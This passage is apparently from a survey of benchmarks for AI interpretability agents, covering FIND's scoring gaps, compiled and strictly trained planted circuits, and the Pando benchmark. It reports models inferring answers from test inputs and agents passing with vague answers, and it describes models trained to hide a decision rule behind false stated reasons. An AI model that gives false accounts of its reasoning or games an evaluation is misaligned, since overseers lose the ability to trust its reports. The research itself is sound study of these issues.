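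In their experiments, such translations passed the swap test perfectly on the Mary-and-John task in language models with random, untrained weights, which cannot do the task. Linear translations, which only rotate the activations, came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. Restricting the test to linear translations therefore makes it informative again, but Sutter and colleagues point out that networks seem to store some information in non-linear ways that the restricted test would miss. The restriction also does not guarantee a unique answer. In Méloux and colleagues' second network, four formulas succeeded even though each of their intermediate steps sat on a single neuron, with no elaborate translation involved.

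### Descriptions that differ only in detail

Two different descriptions of a component can both be true. For the invented neuron of the first section, "responds to words for objects that have a blade" and "responds to words for objects that have a blade, more strongly to knives than to ice skates" are both correct, but the second is more precise. Someone could also describe the same neuron by the weights that feed it, or by the words it makes more likely. These descriptions address different questions, so nobody has to choose between them.

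The two descriptions of exclusive-or conflict. When only b is 1, $p$ is a "yes" under "a or b" but a "no" under "a without b". Méloux and colleagues hold the purpose and the kind of simplification fixed to count only conflicts of this sort, but their definition also counts the same algorithm on different neurons as a conflict. A difference in location matters to someone who wants to know where a computation happens. It matters less to an agent that has to say what one given neuron does, because a second copy elsewhere doesn't make the agent's answer wrong.

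An agent can also resolve some ambiguities by running more experiments. "Objects that have a blade" and "objects that can slice skin" give different answers for "broken glass", so one more test could distinguish them. Identifiability fails only if two or more descriptions still fit equally well after every experiment that the standard of correctness allows.

### What an answer key does with a second valid answer

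Planted testbeds use the builder's description as the answer key, so one description is correct by definition. Chen and colleagues criticise benchmarks built from compiled programs because scoring a circuit by its match with the planted mechanism assumes that there is one correct explanation.

What happens to an equally valid answer depends on what the agent has to describe. For a hand-written function, only the outputs matter. If the builder's key is "a or b, but not both" and the agent submits "a without b, or b without a", the two answers are equivalent. A grader who compares their predictions will accept both, but one who compares wording may reject the agent's answer.

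The risk is greater when the agent has to describe a part of a network. If the answer key for $p$ is "a or b", a grader will reject "a without b", although it fits the neuron exactly as well. Training a network so that its parts follow a known program can ensure that the builder's description passes the swap test, but other descriptions may pass too.

Suppose half the components in a testbed have two valid descriptions, and an agent always finds a valid one but is no more likely to choose the builder's than the other. It will score about 75%, even though all its descriptions are valid. Another agent that tends to describe components as the builder does, perhaps because its language model was trained on papers the builder has read, could score 100%. That tendency would be no advantage on a trained network, which has no builder to agree with. Using published human analyses as the answer key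 would raise the same problem, because it would favor agents that describe components as the experts do.

### Whether there has to be one correct description

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that explanations of a network have a definite target, the "ur-explanation", which is an idealised account of the network's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, in which an explanation gives the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, in which its intermediate steps also match the network's activations at each layer. By the second standard, two algorithms with the same outputs can differ in how well they explain the network.

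They also hold that the ur-explanation is unique. They adapt an argument from the philosophy of science that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories weren't at least roughly true. They argue that a network that predicts well on new data has probably picked up real structure, so there is something inside it to explain. By the same reasoning, an explanation that predicts the activations at every layer and holds up under interventions is probably close to that structure, because its success would otherwise be a coincidence.

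This is a good reason to think that a successful explanation describes something real, but a weaker reason to think that only one explanation can succeed, since Méloux and colleagues found conflicting ones that passed the same tests. Requiring an explanation to match every activation would rule out more of them. Neither "a or b" nor "a without b" reproduces the values 0, 1 and 2 that $p$ takes, and an explanation that did would have to be equivalent to $2a + b - 2m$. But that formula is just the network's own arithmetic, and an equally precise description of a language model would be far too long for a person to use.

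Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on the reader's concepts and purposes. They note that rough steering may need only a coarse explanation, while a guarantee about a critical system may need a detailed one. The ur-explanation could therefore be unique even though the one-sentence descriptions that agents write are not.

Another reply is that uniqueness doesn't matter, because an explanation only has to help people predict or control the network. Méloux and colleagues take this reply seriously and cite a dispute over a method whose interventions may work through a pathway the model normally leaves unused. The method's defenders answered, among other things, that its explanations still allowed prediction and manipulation.

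The choice between the two descriptions doesn't matter for predicting the exclusive-or network's outputs, but it can matter for controlling them. If someone sets $p$ to 0 while only b is 1, the output should drop to 0 according to "a or b, but not both" and stay at 1 according to "a without b, or b without a". It actually becomes 0.5, so either description would mislead a person relying on it. The choice doesn't matter for the uses in which someone has tested an explanation, but an untested intervention is a new use.

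Anyone who accepts this reply also has a reason to change how planted tests are graded. If the goal is prediction and control, graders should score a description by how well it helps people predict and control the component, whether or not it matches the builder's description. The MAIA evaluation already graded descriptions of real neurons this way, but not descriptions of synthetic neurons.

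## Functions written by hand: the FIND benchmark

FIND contains 2,275 hand-written functions. A thousand turn one number into another, a thousand rearrange or replace the letters in a string, and 275 take a word or a name as input. MIT CSAIL, which built FIND, presents it in *AI agents help explain other AI systems* as a "reliable standard" for judging interpretability methods. Schwettmann and colleagues are more cautious in their own paper, calling it a test of necessary but not sufficient abilities. The value of an agent's score depends on how closely the functions resemble trained components, how much help the agent gets, and how strict the scoring is.

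### Complications that the researchers added

To imitate polysemanticity, FIND includes 60 functions that each return a high value for words related to either of two concepts. The researchers picked each pair from a list of 140 concepts they had drawn up, such as winter sports, Greek mythology and road transport. The functions resemble real polysemanticity in one respect, which is that finding one concept gives no hint about the other. For example, a function that responds to winter sports may also respond to words about time.

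But the two concepts count equally. A word related to either should score near 1, so an agent that happens to test the second concept will get a high score. Neuron 136 in ResNet-50, by contrast, responded more weakly to dogs than to snow. A complete description of one of these FIND functions also needs to list only two concepts, both of which have names.

FIND adds random noise to the output of 15% of its numeric functions. The noise follows one of three standard distributions and does not depend on the input. The agent can call a function on the same input as often as it likes, so averaging the outputs helps, though it would not help with neuron 221 in BERT.

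Some FIND functions also have exceptions, the benchmark's version of irregular behaviour. In 15% of the numeric functions, the researchers replaced the outputs for part of the input range with values very close to the function's average. The affected part may be an interval 5 to 20 units long, everything outside such an interval, or everything beyond some point. Another 50 functions state a fact about the input but return "undefined" for one group of inputs. For example, one gives the capital of any country outside South America.

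All of these exceptions have clear boundaries, and the factual ones follow a category that people already use. Trained components can be much less tidy. Haklay and colleagues checked an attention head that earlier researchers had labelled a "previous-token" head. It attended most to the previous token in only 42% of 150 texts, and the other 58% fit no named category.

For a further 15% of the numeric functions, the researchers trained a small neural network to imitate a formula and let the agent query the network. These networks are the only components trained specifically for FIND. Each was trained on inputs between -100 and 100, but the agent can test inputs from -128 to 128. Outside the training range, the network may not follow the formula at all. The agent still sees only inputs and outputs.

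### Neurons played by a language model

The 200 functions that respond to concepts are meant to behave like neurons, but they are not parts of a network. Each is an instruction to Vicuna-13B, an open language model that its developers made by further training Meta's LLaMA. For the plants function, the instruction is to return only 1 if the input is related to plants and botany and only 0 otherwise. The function's value is

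$$s = \frac{p_1}{p_0 + p_1}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities that Vicuna gives to answering 1 and 0.

An entire 13-billion-parameter model therefore stands in for one neuron. The researchers had to write the concept into the instruction, so every such function has a short English description, whereas a neuron in Llama or ResNet-50 may not have one.

Vicuna also adds unplanned irregularities. On ten words that people had listed for each concept, it returned 0.85 on average, against 0.08 for words from other concepts. It did much worse on some concepts. Words about hiking scored only 0.38, and for "the relationship of an element to its class", the right words scored 0.89 but randomly chosen words scored 0.71. An agent that described this last function as responding to nearly everything would be close to the truth but would not match the answer key. The factual functions have a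 similar problem, since Vicuna gave the right fact only 91.2% of the time.

In a published run on the road transport function, GPT-4 got these responses:

| Word | Response |
|---|---|
| car | 0.98 |
| bus | 0.98 |
| motorcycle | 0.95 |
| scooter | 0.54 |
| bicycle | 0.41 |
| train | 0.13 |
| boat | 0.0004 |

"Road transport" does not explain why a bicycle scores less than half as much as a car, or why a train scores three hundred times as much as a boat. This middle range looks more like a trained component than anything the researchers added on purpose, which makes sense because Vicuna is a trained network. But the answer key contains only the instruction, so an agent gains nothing by describing the middle range.

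### Help that a real neuron does not give

FIND's prompts include the complications the agent should expect. According to the prompts for numeric functions, the output may be noisy, the function may combine several operations, and it may behave differently on some interval, which the agent should then describe. According to the prompts for factual functions, the usual rule may fail for some inputs. The agent's stated goal is a "good simple description" that explains most of what the function does, which implies that such a description exists.

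Every function of a given kind comes with the same warnings, so the agent learns what to look for but not whether a particular function has an exception. A researcher studying a real neuron could give an agent a list of complications found in other neurons, but couldn't guarantee that the list was complete. The list in FIND is complete, or would be if Vicuna followed its instructions perfectly.

In some runs, the agent also gets ten starting examples with the function's response to each. For a concept function, two of the ten are words that people listed as related to the concept, and the rest are unrelated. Schwettmann and colleagues compare these examples to the strongly activating inputs that researchers find by running a large dataset through a network. An agent working on a real neuron could have such inputs, but they would be less reliable clues. The two related words in FIND come from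 people who knew the concept, whereas a dataset search selects inputs by the neuron's responses and can miss a concept that the dataset barely covers or that the neuron responds to weakly.

### How much a vague answer can earn

For a numeric function $f$, the agent writes a program $g$ that tries to reproduce it. The score compares the two between -128 and 128:

$$\text{error} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^2\big]}$$

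The agent succeeds if the error is below 0.1. Because the formula averages over the whole range, the agent can be wrong about a small part of it and still succeed. Schwettmann and colleagues publish a run in which the function is 9.7 for low inputs and drops to 0.7 around $x = 5.7$. GPT-4 tested every whole number from -50 to 50 and saw the output fall from 8.05 at 5 to 1.23 at 7. It then wrote that the drop happens between -6 and 0. Its program has an error of about 0.04 under the formula, which counts as a success.

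An agent can also pass without finding a planted exception. Take the absolute value function, $|x|$, with an interval from -10 to 10 where it returns 64 instead, its average over the range. An agent that answers "absolute value" is badly wrong on 20 of the 256 units. On those 20 units, its average squared error is about 3,489, and the average of $f(x)^2$ over the whole range is about 5,779. The result is

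$$\text{error} \approx \frac{(20/256) \times 3489}{5779} \approx 0.047$$

which is less than half the limit. An interval of 20 units is the longest that FIND uses for this kind of exception. When an exception covers half the range, missing it can cost the agent the pass.

The denominator creates another gap because it is large for any function whose values lie far from zero. For example, a sine wave of amplitude 5 centered on 20 has an average squared value of 412.5. The answer "always 20" has an average squared error of 12.5, so its normalized error is 12.5/412.5, or about 0.03, and an agent could pass without noticing the wave.

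String functions are scored much more strictly, because the agent's program must return exactly the right string for all ten test inputs. Ten tests can still miss mistakes on unusual inputs. *CodeARC* (2025), a benchmark of 1,114 hidden programs, gives agents an automatic search for inputs on which their program and the hidden one disagree. In one of its examples, a candidate program that checked whether elements were unique passed every example the agent had been given, then failed on an input containing elements that Python cannot put in a set. Ten fixed tests would have caught that mistake only if one of them contained such an element.

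FIND scores descriptions in words with a multiple-choice test. A language model acts as judge. It reads the agent's description and three examples of inputs with their outputs, one from the function described and two from other functions of the same kind. The judge picks the example that fits the description, and repeats this ten times for each function. For concept functions, the judge sees only three words as examples, such as "Athena", "skiing" and "GPU". Random guessing would be right one time in three on average.

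Suppose an agent describes the road transport function as "responds to words about transport". That description also fits about five of the other 139 single concepts: transport, air transport, rail transport, aircraft and cycling. If the two wrong words come from randomly chosen single concepts, both fall outside these five about 93% of the time, and the vague description works as well as the exact one. If, in the remaining cases, the judge guesses among the words that fit, the description scores about 96% overall. It would score much lower only if the wrong words were deliberately chosen from related concepts.

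The researchers tried having GPT-4 compare descriptions directly with the correct ones, but it also treated "transportation" and "road transportation" as the same. They chose the multiple-choice test because it was more sensitive.

A description loses few points for missing a planted exception. Only two of the ten test examples for such a function come from the exception, so the agent can get eight right without knowing about it. It may also get the other two right, because a judge that believes the function gives capitals may still choose "Peru, undefined" over "ruby, red". Schwettmann and colleagues report that GPT-4 missed the exception in almost every case, yet it scored slightly higher on factual functions with exceptions than on those without. They think this happened because the test is lenient.

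An agent that finds only one of the two concepts in an "or" function loses more. If the ten test words are split evenly between the concepts, it gets five right and guesses about a third of the others correctly, scoring roughly 0.67. That is double the chance rate, and in their illustrations the researchers count any description that scores above chance as a success.

The judge did not cause these problems. The researchers trained it on 30,000 examples made from correct descriptions of FIND's functions, and when given a correct description, it picks the right example at least 95% of the time. People also took the same test on GPT-4's descriptions of 25 concept functions and 25 factual ones, and their scores for individual functions had a correlation of about 0.9 with the judge's. They scored the vague descriptions about as highly as the judge did.

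### GPT-4's scores and what newer models might get

The best agent in the 2023 experiments ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time. The table gives its scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Functions | Scoring | Agent alone | Starting examples only | Starting examples and experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | program, error below 0.1 | 0.33 | | |
| Strings | program, exact match | 0.23 | | |
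| Strings | multiple choice | 0.82 | | |
| Concepts | multiple choice | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Facts | multiple choice | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

The two string rows cover the same functions. GPT-4 usually described a function well enough for the judge to recognise an example of it, but it reproduced the function less than a quarter of the time.

Guessing also inflates the multiple-choice scores. If each of an agent's descriptions is either right or useless, and a share $k$ of them are right, its expected score is $k + (1-k)/3$. A score of 0.56 on concepts then means the agent described about 34% of them correctly, and 0.82 on strings means about 73%. These corrections are rough because real descriptions are often partly right. Llama-2, an earlier Meta model, scored 0.34 on concepts by itself, about what guessing would earn. It often made up the function's responses instead of running it.

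GPT-4 struggled with concepts mostly because it searched poorly. It tended to begin with everyday words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function for arachnids or *The New York Times*. Given two related words, it scored 0.89 without running any experiments, and running them did not improve the score. So the 0.89 mostly reflects GPT-4's ability to name what two words have in common rather than its ability to investigate. Experiments did help with the factual functions, raising the score from 0.74 to 0.92.

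These results are three years old, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of FIND with a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest substitute is BBQ-Bench, which Wu, Zhang and Zhang built in autumn 2025. It has 20 hidden functions, half on numbers and half on strings. After each round of queries, the model predicts the function's output on a set of test inputs, and it solves the task when all its predictions are right.

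Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 92.5% of the tasks in BBQ-Bench, more than a group of 12 first-year MIT students. It identified $3a - 10b + 5c$ in three queries and a cubic polynomial in four, the fewest possible without guessing. A model like this would very probably beat GPT-4's score of 0.33 on FIND's numeric functions by a wide margin, although BBQ-Bench lacks FIND's noise and corrupted intervals and has far fewer functions.

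Some failures in BBQ-Bench would matter a great deal on a real network. In one task, the function shifts each letter of a string by an amount that depends on its alphabetical rank in the string. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 kept submitting strings whose letters were already in alphabetical order, where rank and position match, so it concluded that the shift depended on position. When it finally tried an unsorted string, late in the run, it did not notice that the result contradicted its theory. An agent that tested neuron 221 only on Quora questions would make the same mistake.

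Wu and colleagues also noticed models working out the answer from the test inputs. In one task, GPT-5.1's leading hypothesis was about repeated letters, but it switched to the right rule after receiving the test strings, many of which contained "ab". Wu and colleagues suggest asking for a program or a written explanation instead, as FIND does.

Even the strongest models can fail to work out hidden functions that are complicated enough. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), agents rebuild electronic circuits that they can study only through the pins. GPT-6 Astra fully passed 12 of 36 trials and Claude Opus 5.5 fully passed 14, while four models from Chinese developers passed none. So a high score on BBQ-Bench, and probably on FIND, reflects both the model's ability and the simplicity of the functions.

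### Why a failure says more than a pass

It is easier to tell why an agent failed on a simple function than in a realistic research setting, where it is hard to tell which part of a complicated setup caused a result. Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) therefore used simple hidden systems in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o examples of a hidden program, grammar or equation. Its descriptions stopped improving after about ten examples, while a statistical procedure that weighs every candidate rule against the data kept improving up to 100. GPT-4o was therefore failing to extract information that the data contained.

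GPT-4o did better when it chose its own queries. When Geng and colleagues gave the same queries and answers to a fresh copy of the model, the copy did worse than the model that had chosen them, so part of the benefit came from forming and testing its own guesses. An agent that cannot form and test guesses about a formula is unlikely to do so about an attention head, where the data are messier and no rule may fit exactly.

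Even so, a failure on FIND counts against an agent only if real networks require the missing ability. GPT-4's low score on concepts is weak evidence of this, because a real interpretability agent would normally have a list of strongly activating inputs, and a similar list removed most of the problem. Exact string matching may also be stricter than necessary, since an approximate account of a neuron can still be useful. The missed exceptions are more serious, because GPT-4 almost never found one even though its prompt mentioned that an exception was possible.

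An agent that passes FIND may still be unable to explain a real neuron. Suppose that explaining one takes both the ability to choose inputs that separate rival guesses and the ability to recognise when a description that fits all the data so far would fail on another kind of text. If FIND requires only the first ability, an agent that fails it cannot explain the neuron. An agent that passes can explain the neuron only if it also has the second ability, and even a perfect FIND score gives no information about that.

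There is a little evidence that abilities of this sort do not always improve together. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on sparse autoencoder features, compared four models' results with their scores on a general index of model ability. The models' ranking on activation selectivity matched the index exactly, but on causal steering the rank correlation was only 0.4. With four models, a correlation of 0.4 is hardly distinguishable from none, and even the perfect match could be luck. But if the pattern holds, stronger models will quickly get better at finding what a component responds to, and much less predictably at working out what it does.

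FIND cannot test that second kind of knowledge. Its concept functions produce a number that nothing else uses, so they have no effects for an agent to discover. Schwettmann and colleagues acknowledge that most interpretability work looks inside the network, and they intended to add problems in which an agent can examine the separate steps of a function. Such problems require a testbed with internal parts, and the researchers must know what each part does.

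## Known circuits trained into transformers

A testbed with known internal parts can be built from a short program. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns such programs into the weights of a transformer without training. One example program computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter "x". For "x a c x", it outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Its first operation marks each token with 1 if it is an "x" and 0 otherwise, and its second averages the marks up to the current position.

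Tracr draws a graph of the operations and lists every value that each operation can produce. It then translates each operation into hand-built blocks. An operation on a single token becomes an MLP layer, and one that gathers information from other positions becomes an attention head. Tracr then assigns the blocks to layers, reserves a separate part of each token's running list of numbers for each variable, and writes out the weights. In the "x" example, the list has 14 entries, with twelve for the input, one for the mark and one for the fraction.

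This layout makes the answer key exact, but ordinary training doesn't produce anything like it. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, note that most weights and activations in a compiled transformer are zero and that no two features share a direction. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to translate compiled weights back into source code. It reproduced more than 30% of the programs exactly, and over 70% of the programs it wrote behaved the same as the originals. An agent could exploit the same regularity in compiled weights.

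Lindner and colleagues tried to make their transformers more realistic by compressing the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, into fewer entries. This forces variables to share directions. Gupta and colleagues object that compression leaves the model's structure unchanged, so parts that were entirely zero stay in the model.

### Training by swapping values

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) uses a different method, interchange intervention training. Researchers pair each variable in a program with a component of an ordinary network, then train the network so that swapping a component's value between two inputs has the same effect on the output as swapping the paired variable in the program. Gupta and colleagues added a loss term for unpaired components and used this strict version to build InterpBench, a set of 86 small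 transformers.

Let $H$ be the program, $N$ the network, $b$ a base input with correct output $y_b$, and $s$ a second input. The notation $v \leftarrow s$ means that $v$ takes the value it would have had on $s$. Each pair of inputs contributes three losses:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{behaviour:} \quad & \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\; N(b)\big)\\
\text{interchange:} \quad & \text{Loss}\big(H_{v \leftarrow s}(b),\; N_{c(v) \leftarrow s}(b)\big)\\
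\text{strictness:} \quad & \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\; N_{u \leftarrow s}(b)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

Here $c(v)$ is the component paired with variable $v$, and $u$ is a component outside the circuit. The first loss penalises wrong answers, the second penalises circuit components that don't play their assigned roles, and the third penalises any change in the answer when $u$ gets a different value.

Gupta and colleagues illustrate the need for the third loss with a network that should compute $3x + 2$. In the following invented version, the program has one variable, $3x$, paired with component A. The network has two more components, B and C, and adds everything up:

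$$A = 3x, \qquad B = x, \qquad C = -x, \qquad \text{output} = A + B + C + 2$$

Take $b = 1$ and $s = 4$.

| Value swapped | Output the losses ask for | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 5 |
| A | 14 | 14 |
| B | 5 | 8 |
| C | 5 | 2 |

The network passes the first two tests perfectly, although B and C both affect its output. The strictness loss detects this, with a squared error of 9 in each of the last two rows. To remove the error, training has to hold B and C each constant across inputs.

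Gupta and colleagues trained their main models until they passed both kinds of swap test on every validation example. Components outside the circuit often changed the answer in models trained without the strictness loss. In all 16 main models, which were trained with it, the average effect of such a component was close to zero and never above 9%.

### How realistic the planted transformers are

Gupta and colleagues compared networks compiled by Tracr, strictly trained networks, and networks trained in the ordinary way on the same task. They first measured how the weights were distributed in one layer of the "x" model. The divergence from the ordinary network was 6.87 for the compiled network and 0.16 for the strictly trained one, where 0 means identical distributions.

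The second measure used ACDC, an algorithm that works backwards through a network and discards connections whose replacement barely changes the output. The researchers ran ACDC at many settings, disabled the connections it discarded and recorded the remaining accuracy. Averaged over five tasks, these accuracies had a correlation of 0.80 between strict and ordinary networks and 0.57 between compiled and ordinary ones. ACDC also tended to find the circuit less easily in strict networks than in compiled ones.

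These are real gains over compiled weights, but the "ordinary" networks in the comparison are also tiny transformers that learned one small algorithm, and they are much easier to resemble than a language model. Dropping the strictness loss also gave slightly more natural values on both measures, 0.12 and 0.86, although Gupta and colleagues consider the differences too small to support a conclusion.

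The training losses remove some of the complications found in ordinary trained networks. In GPT-2 small, for example, backup heads restore the answer when the main head's output changes. If a planted network had such a backup, swapping the main head's value would change the program's output but not the network's, so the interchange loss would train the backup away. For most of the models, Gupta and colleagues also swapped a random selection of components outside the circuit at once, to discourage backups among them.

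The strictness loss penalises computation outside the intended circuit. Each model performs only one task, so there is no sharing between tasks. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and left sparse autoencoders out of their tests because the models have too few features. A planted component can still spread its work over its own neurons, since the training constrains whole heads and MLP layers but not their internals.

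InterpBench includes a small transformer with a simplified version of the circuit for completing the Mary-and-John sentences planted in it. Swapping the value of the median component in that circuit changes the answer 99% of the time, and swapping any component outside it does so at most 0.1% of the time. In GPT-2 small, where the circuit arose naturally, the medians are 1.4% inside the published circuit and 0.8% outside it, and some outside components have larger effects than some inside ones. These figures leave out GPT-2's first MLP layer, which has an effect of 99.9% but which the original study did not analyse. An agent that swaps one value at a time would therefore see a clear effect in the planted circuit but almost no effect from most components of the natural one.

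Even in planted models, the known circuit does not always reproduce the model by itself, and how well it does so depends partly on the test. When Gupta and colleagues replaced every component outside the circuit with its average value, accuracy on the classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. On the "x" task, accuracy was zero when answers had to be within 0.05 of the original and 84% when the tolerance was 0.25. The researchers attribute such drops to activations leaving their normal range and expect realistic models to behave the same way.

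### Discovery algorithms on planted circuits

Most tests on these transformers score circuit-finding algorithms, which have to list a circuit's connections without describing what those connections do. Gupta and colleagues ran five algorithms on their 16 main models and measured how well each algorithm's scores separated true connections from false ones. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen true connection ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance.

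ACDC did significantly better than subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the network's components. An earlier comparison, mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, found the two about equal. ACDC also did better than edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate what ACDC measures by experiment. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as a value inside the network changes. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which averages gradients at several intermediate points, was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

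The researchers found unusually small gradients in the models, possibly because they had trained the models to perfect scores on the swap tests. That may be why two of the gradient methods did badly. If so, the ranking partly reflects how the circuits were planted and would not carry over to networks with ordinary gradients.

### Do planted and natural circuits rank methods alike?

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, scored the same algorithms on a planted circuit and on four language models. The planted model follows the InterpBench recipe for the Mary-and-John task and has six layers of four heads each. The language models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, and the tasks include the Mary-and-John sentences, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions.

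Nobody knows the true circuits in the language models, so Mueller and colleagues score how closely a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. Let $m$ be the strength of the model's preference for the right answer over the answer to an altered input. For a circuit $C$, with the rest of the network $N$ running on values from the altered input, they compute

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\, dk$$

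where $\varnothing$ is the network with everything replaced and $C_k$ is the circuit a method picks when it may keep a share $k$ of the connections. A CMD of 0 means that the circuit matches the full model at every size.

The table covers the three natural cases in which all ten methods ran. Most of the methods estimate the effect of replacing a value, but they differ in what they replace it with and how they estimate the effect.

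| Method | Planted circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2, names, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, names, CMD | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Gradient, average value | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Gradient, learned value | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Gradient, value from another input | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
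| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Similarity of signals, no intervention | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients, neurons only | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Gradient, neurons only | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Exact replacement of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Mueller and colleagues don't report how well the rankings agree, but their scores allow a rough calculation. Leaving out random scores, the rank correlation between methods' scores on the planted circuit and on GPT-2 for the same task is -0.03, which means no agreement. With Qwen it is 0.65 on the names task and 0.55 on multiple choice. The correlation between GPT-2 and Qwen is only 0.47 on the names task, so by this measure the planted circuit predicts Qwen's ranking at least as well as GPT-2 does. All these correlations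 are imprecise because there are only ten methods and many of their scores are nearly tied.

Exact replacement accounts for much of the difference from the GPT-2 results, because it was the best method on GPT-2 but scored worse than random on the planted circuit. Without it, the correlation rises to 0.35. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it is slow. They also note that it tests each connection separately, so it can miss the effect of removing several together.

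The clearest conflict between the planted circuit and the language models involves two methods, one that replaces values with an average and one that replaces them with values from another input. The first scored higher on the planted circuit, 0.78 to 0.73, but the second did better on all 11 combinations of language model and task. However, the CMD test itself replaces values with those from another input, which favours the second method. The gap of 0.05 on one planted model may also be noise.

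The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of planting a circuit from the effect of using a different score. AUROC measures whether a method found the builder's connections, while CMD measures whether the chosen connections behave like the model, which very different circuits can do. Reporting CMD on the planted model as well would show how much of the disagreement comes from the score, but Mueller and colleagues give only its AUROC. The evidence on transfer is mixed. One method that did well on the planted circuit also did well on the natural models, but the planted results were a poor guide to how the other methods ranked.

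*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. Its results table has no planted-circuit score for any of these methods, so it offers little help in comparing performance on planted and natural circuits. It does show that a method's score on one natural model may reveal little about its score on another. On the same task, a method that scores whole paths through the network had a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 and 0.57 on Qwen.

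Gupta and colleagues argue that InterpBench is still useful as a worst-case test, because a method that can't find circuits in these small models won't give faithful results on large ones. The small gradients and the scores for exact replacement are evidence against this. A method can fail on a planted circuit because of how the circuit was planted, yet match GPT-2's behaviour better than any competing method.

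### Interpretability agents on planted circuits

Mueller, Arad and their colleagues scored algorithms, and nobody seems to have published a test in which an interpretability agent searches for a planted circuit. The closest is a test by Khan and colleagues, who gave their agent HyVE an InterpBench circuit and had it explain the circuit's components.

These circuits are small, with 1.94 components on average, and 120 of the 163 components are MLP layers. The agent assigns each component one of five roles, and 72 of the 163 are "mappers", which convert one value into another. Always answering "mapper" would be right 44% of the time, compared with 79% for the best agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some programs apply a single operation to each element, such as cubing it. If one MLP layer performs the whole computation, describing that layer amounts to describing the task, which the agent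 can infer from the five input-output examples it receives.

Khan and colleagues found signs of this when they gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. It ran a causal experiment on only 15 of them. For four circuits, it worked out the task from the examples without loading the model. It still described the overall task as accurately as HyVE, with both scoring 0.767. Removing HyVE's causal tests lowered its component-description scores by only 0.01 to 0.07, depending on the language model.

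Agents can therefore earn much of their score on these circuits without the experiments that a natural circuit requires. Claude and Gemini, almost level on the planted circuits, were far apart on the addition circuit in Llama-3-8B. GPT-5.4, well behind both on the planted circuits, beat Gemini on the Llama one:

| Language model running HyVE | Description score, planted circuits (out of 1) | Correct descriptions, Llama circuit (out of 10) |
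|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 6 |

Skill at designing experiments doesn't explain the change in ranking. On a sample of planted components, human raters gave GPT-5.4's test plans 1.71 out of 2, Gemini's 1.41 and Claude's 1.24, yet Claude did best on the Llama circuit. GPT-5.4's code probably held it back on the planted circuits, since only 52% of its runs finished without an error.

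## Implanted behaviours made harder to discover

An agent may discover a behaviour that researchers trained into a model by asking the model about it, since many model organisms reveal their behaviour under light questioning. If the agent can both chat with the model and read its activations, researchers may credit the activation-reading tool for an answer that came from the chat.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder. Their benchmark controls each model's statements about itself. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. One scenario is deciding whether to buy a car based on its description, and the others are choosing films and judging whether a request breaks a policy. Every description has ten fields, such as brand, price and horsepower, and the rule is a decision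 tree that uses one to four of them.

A third of the models learned to give only an answer. Another third learned to add a true reason, such as "yes, because logging = Off". The rest learned to add a false reason, taken from a second decision tree that shares no fields with the real one.

### What a tool adds when the model can't be trusted

The agent in Pando receives ten random descriptions with the model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool on those ten. It doesn't choose its experiments. GPT-5.1 writes a rule, and GPT-4.1 applies the rule to 90 other descriptions. To ask a model for its reason, the researchers begin its reply with its own answer and the word "because", then let it write ten more tokens. The table shows the percentage of the model's decisions that the agent predicted correctly. Each figure is an average over 240 models, with a margin of about two points.

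| Information beyond the ten examples | Models that give no reason | Models that give true reasons | Models that give false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
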